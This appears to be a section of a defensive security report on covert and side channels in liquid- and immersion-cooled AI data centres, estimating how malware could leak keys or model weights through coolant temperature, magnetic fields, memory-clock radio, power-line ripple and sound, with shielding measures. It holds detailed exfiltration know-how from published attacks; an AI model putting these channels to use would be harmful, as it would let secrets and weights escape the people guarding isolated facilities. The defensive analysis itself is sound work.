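The same records may contain a much faster channel. Summit's monitoring system collected power and temperature readings from each of its 4,626 computers every second, and Summit's engineers combined them with data from the cooling plant. Malware that varied one computer's power use could encode a message in those readings without warming the coolant, at perhaps one bit every few seconds. If an operator exports such detailed readings from an isolated network, they are a more important risk than the coolant.

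A second computer on the same loop would be a poorer receiver. Even if all 72 GPUs in a rack changed their power together, the mixed coolant would warm by only 0.84°C, and the CDU would remove most of that change. The receiving chip's own workload would also change its temperature by many degrees. For this reason, motherboard sensors were more useful than processor sensors in both *BitWhisper* and *HVACKer*, and a sensor at a tray's coolant inlet might serve the same purpose.

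Sending data from the cooling system to the servers should be easier. If malware in the CDU's controls raised the supply temperature by 2°C, the coolant entering every rack would warm by 2°C, with no dilution. An idle chip would warm by about the same amount, which its sensors could detect. As with pump signals, the attacker would first need access to the cooling controls. This would resemble the air conditioner attack, except that the coolant would carry the signal directly to the chips.

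### Cooling shared by tenants or secure zones

The best-studied thermal leak in data centres travels through air. Islam, Ren and Wierman (2017), in *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers*, simulated the same kind of attack as the later microphone study, in which a malicious customer tries to overload the power supply when other customers are busy. The attacker had six racks and measured the temperature of the air entering its own servers. Some of that air had passed through other customers' racks, and their heat took up to 100 seconds to arrive.

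A simple temperature threshold caught only 3.9% of the opportunities, because nearby racks warmed the sensors more than distant ones did. The attacker caught 54%, the same rate as with microphones, by using a model of how air moved through the room and a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements. About half of the attacks succeeded. Barriers between hot and cold air made this method less accurate, but it still did better than attacking at random times.

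Fully liquid-cooled racks release little heat into the room, so they should largely close this side channel. In hybrid-cooled racks, the remaining warm air mostly reveals the activity of parts without cold plates. A customer on a shared coolant loop might look for the same information in the supply temperature, but the CDU regulates that temperature, which would hide much of it. Anyone who can read the CDU's records, such as the operator, would see the customers' combined heat output far more clearly.

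*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes protections for AI facilities against the most capable state attackers. The March 2026 draft calls areas that may hold protected information Red Zones, and it lists the isolation of cooling, power and fire suppression shared between them as an open question. It also allows Black Zones, which have no network path to that information, in the same building. A cooling loop shared between a Red Zone and a Black Zone would be more worrying than one shared between two Red Zones, because the cooling records on the Black side might have weaker protection.

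Separate CDUs for each zone would weaken a thermal signal but not remove it if the CDUs passed their heat to the same building water. That water could dilute the signal greatly. Summit's loop carried about 3,300 gallons per minute, according to OLCF, so an extra 72 kW of heat would warm it by only about 0.08°C.

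## Do higher currents make a dense rack leak more?

Denser racks draw more current, which strengthens the magnetic field close to the rack. Radio emissions hardly change, because they depend more on clocks, memory traffic and gaps in the metal than on total power. On the power feed, a single GPU becomes harder to pick out, but large training jobs cause swings of several megawatts. Liquid cooling causes little of this directly, but it makes such dense racks possible.

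### Thousands of amperes at 50 volts

Current is power divided by voltage. NVIDIA's NVL72 racks distribute power to their trays at about 50 V, so a rack that draws 130 kW carries 2,600 A, and a Vera Rubin rack at 227 kW carries about 4,500 A. A 15 kW cloud rack would need 300 A at the same voltage.

Liquid cooling directly helps a rack carry higher currents only at the busbar. The heat in a busbar grows with the square of the current, so 4,500 A produces about three times as much heat as 2,600 A in the same bar. Vera Rubin's liquid-cooled busbar can remove that heat without needing much thicker copper.

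A higher voltage would reverse the trend toward higher currents. At 800 V, a 130 kW rack needs about 160 A. In 2025, NVIDIA announced a move to 800 V, with large-scale production scheduled for 2027 alongside a later rack design. Its NVL72 racks use the lower voltage, so currents of thousands of amperes will probably remain common for years.

### Why the magnetic field fades quickly

A current of I amperes in a long, straight wire produces a magnetic field of μ₀I/(2πr) at a distance of r metres, where μ₀ is a constant. At 1 m, 260 A would produce 52 microtesla (µT), about the strength of the Earth's field. But a rack's supply and return conductors run side by side with opposite currents, and their fields nearly cancel. What remains is roughly

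B ≈ μ₀ × I × d / (2πr²)

where d is the spacing between the conductors. The field therefore falls to a quarter each time the distance doubles.

Only a change in the current can carry a message. If the power of a 130 kW rack changes by a tenth, the current at 50 V changes by 260 A. With the conductors 10 mm apart, the field changes by about 0.5 µT at 1 m, and the formula gives a hundredth of that at 10 m. The table shows the change at 1 m for different loads.

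| Change in power | Current at 50 V | Field at 1 m, 50 V | Field at 1 m, 800 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU, 1 kW | 20 A | 0.04 µT | 0.0025 µT |
| A tenth of a 130 kW rack, 13 kW | 260 A | 0.52 µT | 0.033 µT |
| All 72 GPUs, 72 kW | 1,440 A | 2.9 µT | 0.18 µT |

These idealised figures assume that the whole change flows along the full busbar, although each tray draws its share at a different height. The steel frame would also distort the field. At 10 m the formula overestimates the field, because a busbar about 2 m long is too short to treat as an endless wire. The field from the 260 A change would be closer to 0.001 µT than to 0.005 µT at that distance.

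The last column also overstates what 800 V would achieve. A GPU's circuits run at around 1 V, so delivering 1 kW takes about 1,000 A over the last few centimetres, whatever voltage enters the rack. If that current flowed around a loop of 1 cm², the field would be about 10 µT at 10 cm but only 0.01 µT at 1 m. So a higher supply voltage would weaken the field around the rack but not the field a few centimetres from the chip.

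Malware on one GPU gains nothing from the rack's total current. An accelerator that draws 1 kW at 50 V takes 20 A, which is less than the roughly 38 A taken by a gaming card that draws 450 W at 12 V. Some trays convert the supply to 12 V internally, which raises the accelerator's current to 83 A over a short path.

### Magnetic signals from processors and GPUs

In *ODINI*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) showed that malware can send data by varying a processor's workload, which changes the magnetic field around the computer. They measured the field with a commercial magnetometer and tested error rates on a desktop, a small desktop and a twelve-core server. At 1 m and 1 bit/s, the error rate was zero for the server, 10% for the desktop and 20% for the small desktop, although the paper's text gives 10% as the maximum. The often-quoted rate of 40 bit/s worked only with the sensor within about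 5 cm. At 20 cm, 20 to 30% of the bits were wrong.

The server is the best evidence that a more powerful machine can be detected from farther away. Its magnetic field grew most steeply as more cores became active, and the magnetometer detected it at 1.5 m, compared with 1 m for the desktops. But the researchers tested only one server, and they noted that a more sensitive magnetometer would extend the range for every machine.

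A phone is a much poorer receiver. In *MAGNETO*, Guri, Daidakulov and Elovici (2018) used the compass sensor of a Samsung Galaxy S4, which works even in airplane mode. It received 5 bit/s without errors within 3 cm of a desktop, but only 0.2 bit/s with 10% errors at 12.5 cm. Heavy calculations on the same processor reduced the SNR at 5 cm from 9.0 to 3.4 dB. AI accelerators are seldom idle, so malware on them would often face this kind of interference.

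In *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, Xiao, Feng and Han achieved higher rates with three gaming GPUs and a sensor that costs about $3. Their malware made the GPU's current vary hundreds of times a second, while *ODINI* used signals below 50 Hz.

| Study | Receiver | Distance | Rate | Bit errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ODINI* | Magnetometer | 1 m | 1 bit/s | 0–20% |
| *MAGNETO* | Phone | 3 cm | 5 bit/s | 0% |
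| *MAGNETO* | Phone | 12.5 cm | 0.2 bit/s | 10% |
| Xiao and colleagues | $3 sensor | 10 cm | over 130 bit/s | 1.2–3.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues | $3 sensor | 35 cm | 72 bit/s | 5.5% |

Walls did little to block the signal. Xiao and colleagues sent a 256-byte private key through 25 cm of concrete, and another out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. With error correction the rate was 41 bit/s, so the key arrived intact in about 50 seconds. Guri and colleagues also received a signal from 1 m away from a desktop in a Faraday cage. They calculated that a metal box with walls up to 3 mm thick weakens fields below 50 Hz by no more than about 5 dB.

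These rates are high enough to leak keys but far too low for model weights. At 133 bit/s, a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than 130 years to transmit. MIRI leaves magnetic channels out of its proposed defences because the channels' low frequencies limit how much data they can carry.

### Magnetic fields in a crowded rack

Distance is a bigger problem for an attacker in a data hall than the metal around the equipment. The $3 sensor can resolve changes of about 0.001 µT, but Xiao and colleagues recorded background fluctuations of up to 4 µT at 30 cm from an idle computer. In the table of rack currents, only the change from all 72 GPUs comes close to that, and only at 1 m. A receiver can filter out much of the noise if the signal occupies a narrow band, but neighbouring GPUs in the same rack produce similar signals. If the other 71 GPUs changed their power together by 2%, the supply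 current would change by about 28 A, more than the 20 A that malware on one GPU could switch.

A sensor inside the tray avoids this problem. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable. Other GPUs' cables more than 7 mm away did not interfere. The leak was a side channel rather than a covert channel. As a neural network runs, each type of operation draws a characteristic current, and the current drops briefly between operations. A classifier turned the recorded magnetic field into a list of operations, and other models then estimated details such as the size of each layer.

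The team recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. In a separate test, it rebuilt seven well-known image-recognition networks and trained the copies itself. The copies performed about as well as the originals. The attack did not reveal the original weights, and it depended on knowing the hardware. When the team left a GPU model out of the training data, accuracy for that model ranged from 61% to 94%. Unrelated work on the same GPU hid the signal once that work used about 45 to 50% of the GPU's capacity.

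An AI rack would be a harder target for this method. A large language model runs across many GPUs and answers many users at once, a setup Maia and colleagues did not test. Power also reaches the GPUs through busbars and circuit boards instead of loose cables, so an attacker would have to find another place for the sensor, which in practice means planting hardware.

Cold plates do little to change this. Metal weakens a changing magnetic field over a distance called the skin depth, which shrinks as the frequency rises. In copper, it is about 9 mm at 50 Hz and 2 mm at 1 kHz. A plate a few millimetres thick would barely affect the signals in *ODINI*. It could weaken the higher-frequency signals in the GPU experiment, but only if it lay between the source and the sensor, and some of the field would still go around its edges. Fully liquid-cooled racks also lack the magnetic noise that fan motors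 add, but no one appears to have measured whether its absence helps a listener.

### Radio emissions depend on clocks, memory and gaps

A steady current emits no radio waves, however large it is. Radio emission requires a rapidly changing current and a conductor or gap that is not too small compared with the wavelength. At 60 kHz, the wavelength is 5 km, so nothing in a rack is large enough to be an efficient antenna. At 800 MHz, it is 37 cm, and a circuit-board trace, a cable or a seam between two panels can radiate.

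Guri (2022), in *COVID-bit*, used the low end of this range, from 0 to 60 kHz. Malware varied the load on a desktop's processor, and a phone or laptop with a $1 antenna received the emissions from 2 m or more away. At this distance, which is short compared with the wavelength, the antenna mainly picks up the nearby electric and magnetic fields rather than the radio waves the paper describes. These emissions could therefore grow with the current, as other magnetic signals do.

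Memory chips emit signals at much higher frequencies. In most computers, a clock synchronizes the memory and emits a radio signal whose strength changes when a program reads or writes data. In *BitJabber*, Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos used this effect to send data from two Dell desktops, with memory clocks at 800 MHz and about 667 MHz. Their program needed no special privileges. With the antenna close to the computer, they reached 300 kbit/s with less than 1% errors. With the computer 50 cm from a 15 cm concrete wall and the receiver in the next room, they reached 100 kbit/s with less than 0.5% errors.

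The two desktops show how much a computer's design matters. One emitted stronger signals than the other, and its metal case blocked less of them. The team could not say exactly why, but suspected the motherboard, the memory modules and the shape of the case. With metal cases, they could receive a usable signal at about 3 m. When they replaced one metal panel with glass, the range grew to more than 8 m, although the computer's power draw had not changed. In open space, that increase in range corresponds to a signal at least 8.5 dB stronger.

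Hardware that meets the limits on radio interference can still leak through this channel. To meet those limits, manufacturers often vary the clock's frequency slightly, which spreads its energy over many frequencies and lowers the peak. Zhan and colleagues reversed this spreading in software to recover a strong, narrow signal.

GPU memory can also leak data by radio. Xiao and colleagues found that their program, designed for magnetic signals, also changed a radio signal from the GPU's memory at about 5.5 GHz. A directional antenna received the same 133 bit/s from up to 14 m away, with an error rate below 0.7%. That is 40 times the longest range in their magnetic tests, but a Faraday cage would block the radio signal, unlike the magnetic one.

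AI accelerators may behave differently from gaming cards, whose memory sits in separate chips on the circuit board. A large accelerator's fastest memory is in the same package as the processor, with connections only millimetres long, and shorter connections usually radiate less. The rack's general-purpose processors still use memory outside their packages, so *BitJabber* may be more relevant to them than to the GPUs. Nobody appears to have published results from either test on an AI rack.

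### Sealed panels, cold plates and many transmitters

Sealed panels should reduce radio leakage only modestly. At 800 MHz, the skin depth of copper is about 0.002 mm, so almost any metal sheet is thick enough to block the signal, and most of the leakage comes through gaps. A ventilation hole 5 mm wide already blocks most of an 800 MHz wave, which is 37 cm long, so closing the hole changes little. A long, narrow seam leaks much more, because a slot about half a wavelength long (19 cm at 800 MHz, or less than 3 cm at 5.5 GHz) can radiate like an antenna. The quality of the joints therefore matters more than whether the tray has ventilation holes. Cables and coolant pipes that leave the tray can also carry radio-frequency currents out and radiate them.

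A cold plate could either weaken or strengthen emissions. It covers the top of the chip package, which may block some radiation. But a metal plate several centimetres wide can act as an antenna if it picks up high-frequency currents from the chip, especially at several gigahertz. Air-cooled heat sinks can do the same, so replacing one with a cold plate has no predictable effect, and grounding the plate well would matter more than the replacement itself.

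A signal is harder to receive when there are many similar transmitters. Yu, Fu and colleagues criticise most earlier studies of radio signals from memory for assuming an ideal electromagnetic environment and a transmitter and receiver that stay still. Zhan and colleagues worked in an office with ordinary interference from radio stations, phone masts and other electronics, but without thousands of identical memory clocks.

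The earlier estimate for the sound of one GPU among 71 equally loud neighbours also works for radio. In a band 25 MHz wide, the range that the fastest *BitJabber* signal used, the capacity is

C = 25,000,000 × log₂(1 + 1/71) ≈ 504,000 bit/s

With 7,200 sources, as in a hall of 100 racks, the data rate falls to about 5,000 bit/s, the rate in MIRI's estimate for model weights. A practical receiver would get less, because the other memory clocks emit signals much like the target's. As with sound, a nearby receiver or malware on many servers would raise the rate, so having many similar machines can slow a radio channel without blocking it.

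A dense rack puts more radiating sources in a small space, which gives an attacker more possible transmitters but also more interference. Neither density nor liquid cooling determines how strongly each chip radiates.

### Signals on the power feed

Changes in a computer's current can also carry data through the voltage on the wires that supply it. All wiring has some resistance, so when one machine draws more current, the voltage falls slightly for everything on the same line. The power supply adds a faint ripple as it switches current on and off, and the ripple changes with the load.

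| Study | Transmitter | Receiver | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PowerHammer* | One computer | Sensor on the wires to its outlet | 1,000 bit/s |
| *PowerHammer* | One computer | Sensor at the building's electrical panel | 10 bit/s |
| Shao and colleagues | One desktop | Another outlet, 27 m away | 28 bit/s |
| Wolf and colleagues | Virtual machine on a rack server | Outlet on the same circuit | at least 1 bit/s |

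In *PowerHammer* (2018), malware changes the processor's workload, and a hidden sensor reads the resulting changes in current. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026), a study of signalling through USB power, lists PowerHammer's two data rates in a comparison of covert channels. The rate at the electrical panel is a hundred times lower than the other because the sensor there measures many devices at once.

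Shao, Islam and Ren, in *Your Noise, My Signal*, avoided much of that interference by using ripples at 40 to 150 kHz from the circuit that shapes the current a power supply draws from the mains. The receiver only had to measure the voltage at an ordinary outlet, which could be in a different room. In tests with seven computers in two buildings, the data rate reached 28 bit/s at 27 m. The computers usually had slightly different ripple frequencies, so one receiver could follow four at once, even in a lab with about 30 active computers.

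Wolf, Larson and Thornton (2026), in *Data Exfiltration from Network-Isolated Virtual Computing Systems with Infrastructure Mediated Power Analysis*, came closest to data-centre conditions, using a rack with several servers and a shared power distribution unit. A virtual machine on one server alternated between idling and full processor load. An oscilloscope at a nearby outlet on the same circuit showed a peak at 30 to 35 kHz while the virtual machine idled, but not under load. At 1 bit/s, the pattern was clear enough to read by eye. They also tried three levels of load to send more data at once, but these were hard to tell apart.

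The result shows that a rack's other equipment does not always hide one machine. But each of those servers had its own power supplies, so the virtual machine could change a large share of one server's load. In an AI rack, a 1 kW change from one GPU is less than 1% of a 130 kW load, and the shared power shelves divide it among many converters. The converters are also likely to be the same model, so their ripple frequencies may overlap, making them harder to separate with Shao and colleagues' method. This disadvantage for the attacker comes from the rack's shared power supply, not its coolant.

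Malware that controlled all 72 GPUs could overcome the dilution, since it could change more than half the rack's load. The signal would still be mixed with the load from other racks on the same feed. Power filters offer limited help against slow signals, because they have to let the mains frequency through.

An attacker who plants hardware does not need high currents, because the device creates its own signal. Household adapters already send network traffic through power wiring, and MIRI treats several megabits per second as the least that an attacker could achieve with a hidden device. At 5 Mbit/s, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 31 hours to send.

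### When thousands of GPUs work in step

Training a large model makes the power draw of an entire hall rise and fall with each training step. Every GPU first computes on its own share of the data. The GPUs then exchange results, and many of them wait until the exchange is complete. Power draw is high during the computation and falls during the wait. These steps typically take seconds or less, much faster than the load changes that matter for coolant temperature.

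Because the GPUs work in step, their changes in power add up. If 10,000 GPUs each vary by 500 W at the same moment, the hall's power changes by 5 MW. If they varied independently, the total would typically change by only about 50 kW. The large swing comes from synchronisation rather than from density or cooling. The same GPUs spread over more racks would produce the same total swing, and packing them densely only concentrates it in fewer cables.

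These swings are a serious obstacle for malware on one GPU. A 1 kW signal is 5,000 times smaller than a 5 MW swing, which gives an SNR of about −74 dB. If the swings acted as flat noise in a band 1 Hz wide, a 256-bit key would take about 140 years to reach a receiver on the hall's main feed. The real time is probably shorter, because training steps repeat regularly and a receiver could filter out much of their effect. A signal at tens of kilohertz would also avoid most of the swing, although the ripple it relies on would still grow and shrink with each step.

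Malware that controlled the training software could instead turn the swings themselves into the signal. A small change in their timing or size would affect the whole hall, and someone might detect it at a substation outside the building. Even a few bits per minute would be enough to leak a key. This attack is conjecture, and malware with that much control might have easier ways to leak one. The change could also slow the training enough for the operator to notice.

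Operators smooth swings in load because these can strain generators and the grid. They do this by storing energy in the racks or by giving work to GPUs that would otherwise sit idle. Smoothing weakens any slow signal that malware adds to the load, but it also removes some of the noise that would hide a faster one.

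## How does immersion cooling differ from cold plates?

Immersion cooling removes every server fan, as full cold-plate cooling does, but it also surrounds the remaining electronics with liquid. Sound leaves mainly through the tank's walls and pipes, and slow changes in heat become even slower. Radio waves pass through the liquid almost unaffected. Nearly all of this is inferred from physics, because there are very few relevant measurements on immersed servers.

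### Single-phase and two-phase tanks

Single-phase tanks usually hold a synthetic oil or a similar liquid, which does not always need a pump. *Enough Hot Air* (2022) describes tanks in which warm liquid rises from the servers, flows to the side and sinks again as a heat exchanger cools it. Two-phase tanks use a fluorocarbon liquid that often boils below 50°C (Keskin, 2024, *Keeping a Cool Head in the Data Center*).

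The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, also distinguishes open baths from enclosed chassis. In an open bath, many servers share one body of liquid, and technicians lift them out from the top. An enclosed chassis is a sealed box that slides into a rack and usually holds its own liquid. *Immersion Requirements* (Brink, Gullbrand and colleagues, 2022) gives the full definitions.

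Few AI accelerators run in immersion cooling in 2026, although there appears to be no public count. DRAMeXchange, a market research service, expects liquid cooling of all kinds to cool about 53% of AI chips this year, but Tom's Hardware reports that operators have mostly chosen cold plates. Instrumental's *What Happened to Immersion Cooling?* explains that modern cold plates already remove nearly all the heat that immersion is meant to handle. The first immersion server that Intel certified uses general-purpose Xeon processors (Supermicro, 2025).

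TrendForce, citing ZDNet, expects NVIDIA to adopt immersion cooling after its Rubin Ultra generation and the market to grow quickly from 2027 or 2028. Energy companies including Shell, Keppel and ExxonMobil are also promoting the technology, according to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine.

### What remains in a submerged server

*Design Guidelines for Immersion-Cooled IT Equipment* (Dymyd, Ciubotaru et al., 2020) tells operators to disable or remove all fans, including those in power supplies, because they would disturb the planned flow of liquid. Some servers will not start without a fan, so installers attach a small device that imitates one. Malware could still send commands to this device, but they would not make a fan turn.

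Immersion cooling also rules out ordinary hard drives, because liquid can enter through their air vents. Dymyd and colleagues allow only solid-state drives and sealed helium-filled drives. Voltage regulators remain, so malware can still cause coil whine.

### How sound leaves a tank

Sound reflects wherever two materials differ strongly in acoustic impedance, which is density multiplied by the speed of sound.

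| Material | Approximate acoustic impedance, kg/(m²·s) |
|---|---|
| Air | 415 |
| Oil | 1,200,000 |
| Water | 1,500,000 |
| Steel | 46,000,000 |

For sound that meets a flat boundary head-on, the share of its power that crosses is

4Z₁Z₂ / (Z₁ + Z₂)²

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the two impedances. From oil to air, this gives

4 × 1,200,000 × 415 / (1,200,415)² ≈ 0.0014

Only 0.14% of the sound power crosses the surface between the oil and the air, a loss of about 29 dB. About 10% crosses from oil into a thick block of steel, and about 99% crosses from oil into water.

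The difference in impedance that keeps most sound from leaving the oil also helps sound enter it. A large flat surface vibrating at a given speed delivers about 2,900 times as much sound power to oil as to air. Only about 0.14% of that power passes from the oil into the air, but in this ideal case a submerged part would still send about four times as much sound power into the room as the same part in air.

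Real parts would probably send less sound into the room, since the liquid also resists their motion. At 10 kHz, it could reduce the movement of a thin circuit board to roughly a tenth, which cuts the sound power to a hundredth. The room would then receive about 14 dB less sound than from a board in open air. The actual figure depends on the shape of the board and how much sound the tank absorbs.

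More sound probably escapes through the tank walls than through the oil's surface. At 10 kHz, a steel wall 2 mm thick is far thinner than the wavelength and moves as a single sheet. It passes about 0.08% of the sound power from oil to air, slightly less than the open surface does, but the walls have a much larger total area. In a tank with the footprint of Intel's 15 kW reference design, filled to a depth of one metre, the walls would release about three times as much sound as the surface. A lid would reduce the surface's share further.

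A vibration sensor on the tank wall would measure the steel's movement directly, avoiding the loss when sound passes into air. Server frames that rest against the tank would carry some vibration into it, bypassing the liquid. The tank's feet could pass vibration to the floor, and the heat exchanger could pass sound to the building water, as in a cold-plate loop. All these routes suit planted hardware better than a phone somewhere in the room.

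### Boiling noise

The coolant in two-phase tanks boils, and its bubbles make a sound that cold plates with a water-based coolant don't. The pitch depends on the size of the bubble. The standard formula for gas bubbles, which fits vapour only roughly, gives about 2 kHz for a bubble with a radius of 1 mm in a fluorocarbon liquid, and about 9 kHz for one of 0.25 mm. Boiling noise could therefore mask coil whine, and the bubbles would also scatter and absorb sound on its way to the tank wall.

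Boiling in a two-phase immersion tank might not be very loud. Much of a kettle's noise comes from bubbles collapsing in water that is still below its boiling point, and the noise fades as all the water reaches that point. The fluid in a two-phase tank normally stays close to its boiling point, so fewer bubbles should collapse.

Malware could also signal through the noise of boiling by changing a chip's workload, since a chip that works harder boils more liquid. It would not need a fan or a pump, but the idea that a listener could pick out one chip among many is conjecture.

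### Sound attacks on submerged data centres

The best experimental evidence that sound can cross liquid and metal comes from attacks that send sound into a server rather than out of it. In *AquaSonic*, Sheldon, Zhu and colleagues (2024) placed a server with four hard drives in an aluminium box under water, as a simple model of an underwater data centre. They played a 5.1 kHz tone from an underwater speaker 6 cm away. As they raised the volume from 26 to 32 dB above the background, the drives' combined write speed fell by 17% to 100%.

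In a lake, an attack from 6.35 m away, the greatest distance the dock allowed, still reduced the speed by 61%. Sound-absorbing foam around the server did not stop the attack and made the processor run hotter. The University of Florida (2024), where most of the team worked, reports that a few minutes of sound permanently destroyed some drives.

These experiments disrupted hard drives but did not show data leaving a server. The tone was far more powerful than coil whine, and the server sat in a box under water instead of in coolant. Sound can generally travel along a path in both directions, but a faint signal might not be detectable at the other end. Solid-state drives were almost immune, so an AI server without hard drives is at little risk from this attack.

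The team's estimate for longer distances is unreliable. The team simulated a military-grade sound source near a steel hull and calculated that the hull would still move by 131 nanometres if the source were 1 km away. The calculation includes the sound absorbed by the water but ignores the sound spreading out, which in open water would reduce its pressure more than ten-thousandfold between 6 cm and 1 km.

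Later work, including *Active Localization of Close-range Adversarial Acoustic Sources for Underwater Data Center Surveillance* (2025) and *On Distributed Sensing and Adversarial Localization of Narrowband Acoustic Sources* (2026), focuses on locating a hostile sound source. The 2026 paper attributes the strong effect partly to the nitrogen inside the enclosure. That is unlikely, because the mismatch in acoustic impedance would let less than 0.01% of sound power cross from thick steel into gas. Sheldon and colleagues give a more plausible explanation, that vibration reaches the drives through solid parts that touch each other.

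Only one study appears to compare how much sound escapes from immersion-cooled and gas-filled enclosures. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a hidden underwater site with 100,000 GPUs. Immersed pods would have no fan noise, but their transformers' hum would pass more easily into the sea because the coolant's acoustic impedance is close to that of seawater. Teague and colleagues expect these two effects to leave both designs about equally loud, and estimate that a floating sensor could detect the site from 5 to 20 km away. Their calculation has an uncertainty of ±15 dB, and the hum would reveal the presence of a large installation but not what it computes.

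On land, a tank has air around it instead of seawater, so its sound should travel much less far outside the pipes.

### Heat in a large volume of liquid

A single-phase tank holds far more liquid per kilowatt than a cold-plate loop, so its temperature changes more slowly. Intel's 15 kW tank has an outer volume of about 950 litres. Suppose that it holds 400 litres of oil, which stores about 1.8 kJ per litre for each degree. The oil alone then needs 720 kJ to warm by 1°C. If it leaves the tank 10°C warmer than it enters, the flow carries away 1.5 kW per degree, and the time constant is

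τ = 720,000 / 1,500 = 480 seconds

or eight minutes, compared with the 12.6 seconds estimated earlier for a GB200 rack with cold plates.

AI servers would need a denser tank. Intel says its design can scale to 180 kW. If such a tank held four times as much oil, with the same 10°C rise, its time constant would be 160 seconds. The table uses three time constants per bit, as in the earlier estimate.

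| | Cold-plate rack | 15 kW tank | 180 kW tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time constant | 12.6 seconds | 8 minutes | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Rate | 95 bits per hour | 2.5 bits per hour | 7.5 bits per hour |
| Time for a 256-bit key | 2.7 hours | 4.3 days | 34 hours |
| Final warming from an extra 1 kW | 0.12°C | 0.67°C | 0.06°C |

These rates assume that the malware controls enough power to produce a readable change and that the oil mixes evenly, which it does not do in real tanks. Dymyd and colleagues warn that warm liquid from a processor heats the components downstream. A sensor in that stream could respond much sooner than one that measures the whole tank.

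In an open bath, warm liquid from one server might reach a neighbouring server. This is less likely between racks with cold plates, because the coolant distribution unit cools the liquid before it enters another rack. No one appears to have tested whether two immersed servers can communicate this way.

In a two-phase tank, extra heat produces more vapour and hardly warms the liquid, which stays near its boiling point. For a typical fluorocarbon, each extra kilowatt boils off roughly 10 grams of liquid per second. The vapour carries the heat to the condenser, so the signal would appear in the condenser's water, or perhaps in the tank's pressure, without the long delay that the large volume of liquid causes in a single-phase tank.

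### Radio waves and the lid

Insulating oil absorbs very little radio energy. A material's loss tangent describes how much energy it absorbs from a changing electric field. With an illustrative loss tangent of 0.001, half a metre of oil would weaken a signal by about 0.05 dB at 800 MHz and 0.4 dB at 5.5 GHz. Some fluorinated liquids would absorb more, especially at several gigahertz. Brink and colleagues require suppliers to report the loss tangent at 20 and 40 GHz, but set no limit on it.

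The oil's surface also blocks little of a radio signal. When a radio wave meets the surface head-on, about 97% of its power passes into the air, compared with 0.14% for sound. Waves that arrive at a shallow angle reflect back into the oil, but in a metal tank many of them would soon reach the surface again at a steeper angle.

Any useful shielding must therefore come from the tank. Metal walls block radio waves well, so the remaining places for leaks are the lid, its seams and the cables. Manufacturers add lids to keep moisture out and vapour in, so a lid may be made of glass or plastic, or rest on a rubber seal that leaves an electrical gap around the edge. The lid of Intel's tank is more than 80 cm wide, so this gap could easily be long enough to radiate at 800 MHz.

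In their guidelines, Dymyd and colleagues recommend bringing cables out at the top of an open tank, where technicians can reach them, but those cables could carry radio-frequency currents past the lid. They also suggest having fewer openings to improve the seal, which might incidentally help with shielding. A metal lid with conductive seals and filtered cables could make a tank a good radio shield, but the same measures would work on a cold-plate rack.

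There appear to be no published measurements of radio emissions from immersed servers. The nearest evidence is Intel's testing of signals on circuit boards in liquid, which Dymyd and colleagues describe. They report a slight rise in losses in their text but a fall in their table, and call the effect on the boards small in both. The liquid affected connectors more, causing stronger reflections at high frequencies. These reflections could alter a server's radio emissions, which the tests did not measure.

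### Which differences have been measured

| Channel | Immersion compared with a fanless cold-plate rack | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fans | No difference | Design guidelines |
| Sound in the room | Probably weaker than from electronics in open air; no comparison with sealed trays | Calculated |
| Sound in walls and pipes | Probably stronger | Calculated; experiments cover only sound entering a submerged box |
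| Boiling noise | Present only in two-phase tanks | Physics; its use as a signal is conjecture |
| Heat, single-phase | Slower, except close to the source | Estimated from a tank's size |
| Heat, two-phase | Moves to the vapour and condenser water | Physics |
| Radio | Depends on the lid and cables, not the liquid | Calculated; no emission measurements |

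## Is a liquid-cooled hall easier or harder to protect?

A fully liquid-cooled hall is easier to shield, because its racks need no air vents, and easier to monitor, because it is quieter. But its coolant pipes cross the boundary of the secure area, and the defender has to isolate the pumps and their controls as carefully as the servers.

### Fewer vents, wider pipes

Every opening in a Faraday cage or other shielded enclosure needs treatment. Air usually passes through a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes, each of which blocks radio waves below a cutoff frequency. A design handbook from NAVFAC, the US Navy's construction command, gives two formulas for round tubes:

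cutoff frequency = 6,929 / D MHz

attenuation = 31.9 × L / D dB

where D is the diameter and L the length, both in inches. The second formula applies well below the cutoff. An empty pipe has to be narrower than about 18 mm to block signals at 10 GHz.

The table shows estimates of the openings that eight racks would need, assuming air moves through the vents at 1,000 feet per minute and coolant flows at 2 metres per second.

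| Eight racks | Vent area, each direction | Pipe bore, each direction |
|---|---|---|
| 136 kW racks cooled only by air (hypothetical) | 17 m² | no pipe |
| GB300, hybrid-cooled | 2.2 m² | 10 cm |
| Vera Rubin, fully liquid-cooled | none for the racks | 17 cm |

The difference matters most for an enclosure around a single rack. At 136 kW, an air-cooled rack would need about 2.1 m² of vent in each direction, more than the area of its front. A fully liquid-cooled rack at 227 kW needs two pipes, each with a bore of about 6 cm. Liquid cooling therefore makes shielding an individual dense rack much more practical.

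Removing vents should help more against sound than against radio, because honeycomb vents already block radio waves but let sound through. Smaller openings also keep people out. *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, the US construction rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence, requires bars or grilles on most ducts larger than 96 square inches (about 620 cm²). The 17 cm pipe has a cross-section of 227 cm², well below that threshold.

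Coolant makes a pipe harder to treat than an air duct of the same width. Radio waves travel about eight times more slowly in a water-based coolant than in air, which lowers the cutoff frequency by the same factor. For the 17 cm pipe, the cutoff falls from about 1,040 MHz to about 120 MHz, so an 800 MHz signal from a memory clock could travel along it. The coolant would absorb only about 30 dB of the signal per metre. An insert with 5 mm channels would block the signal within a few centimetres, but the pumps would have to overcome extra pressure.

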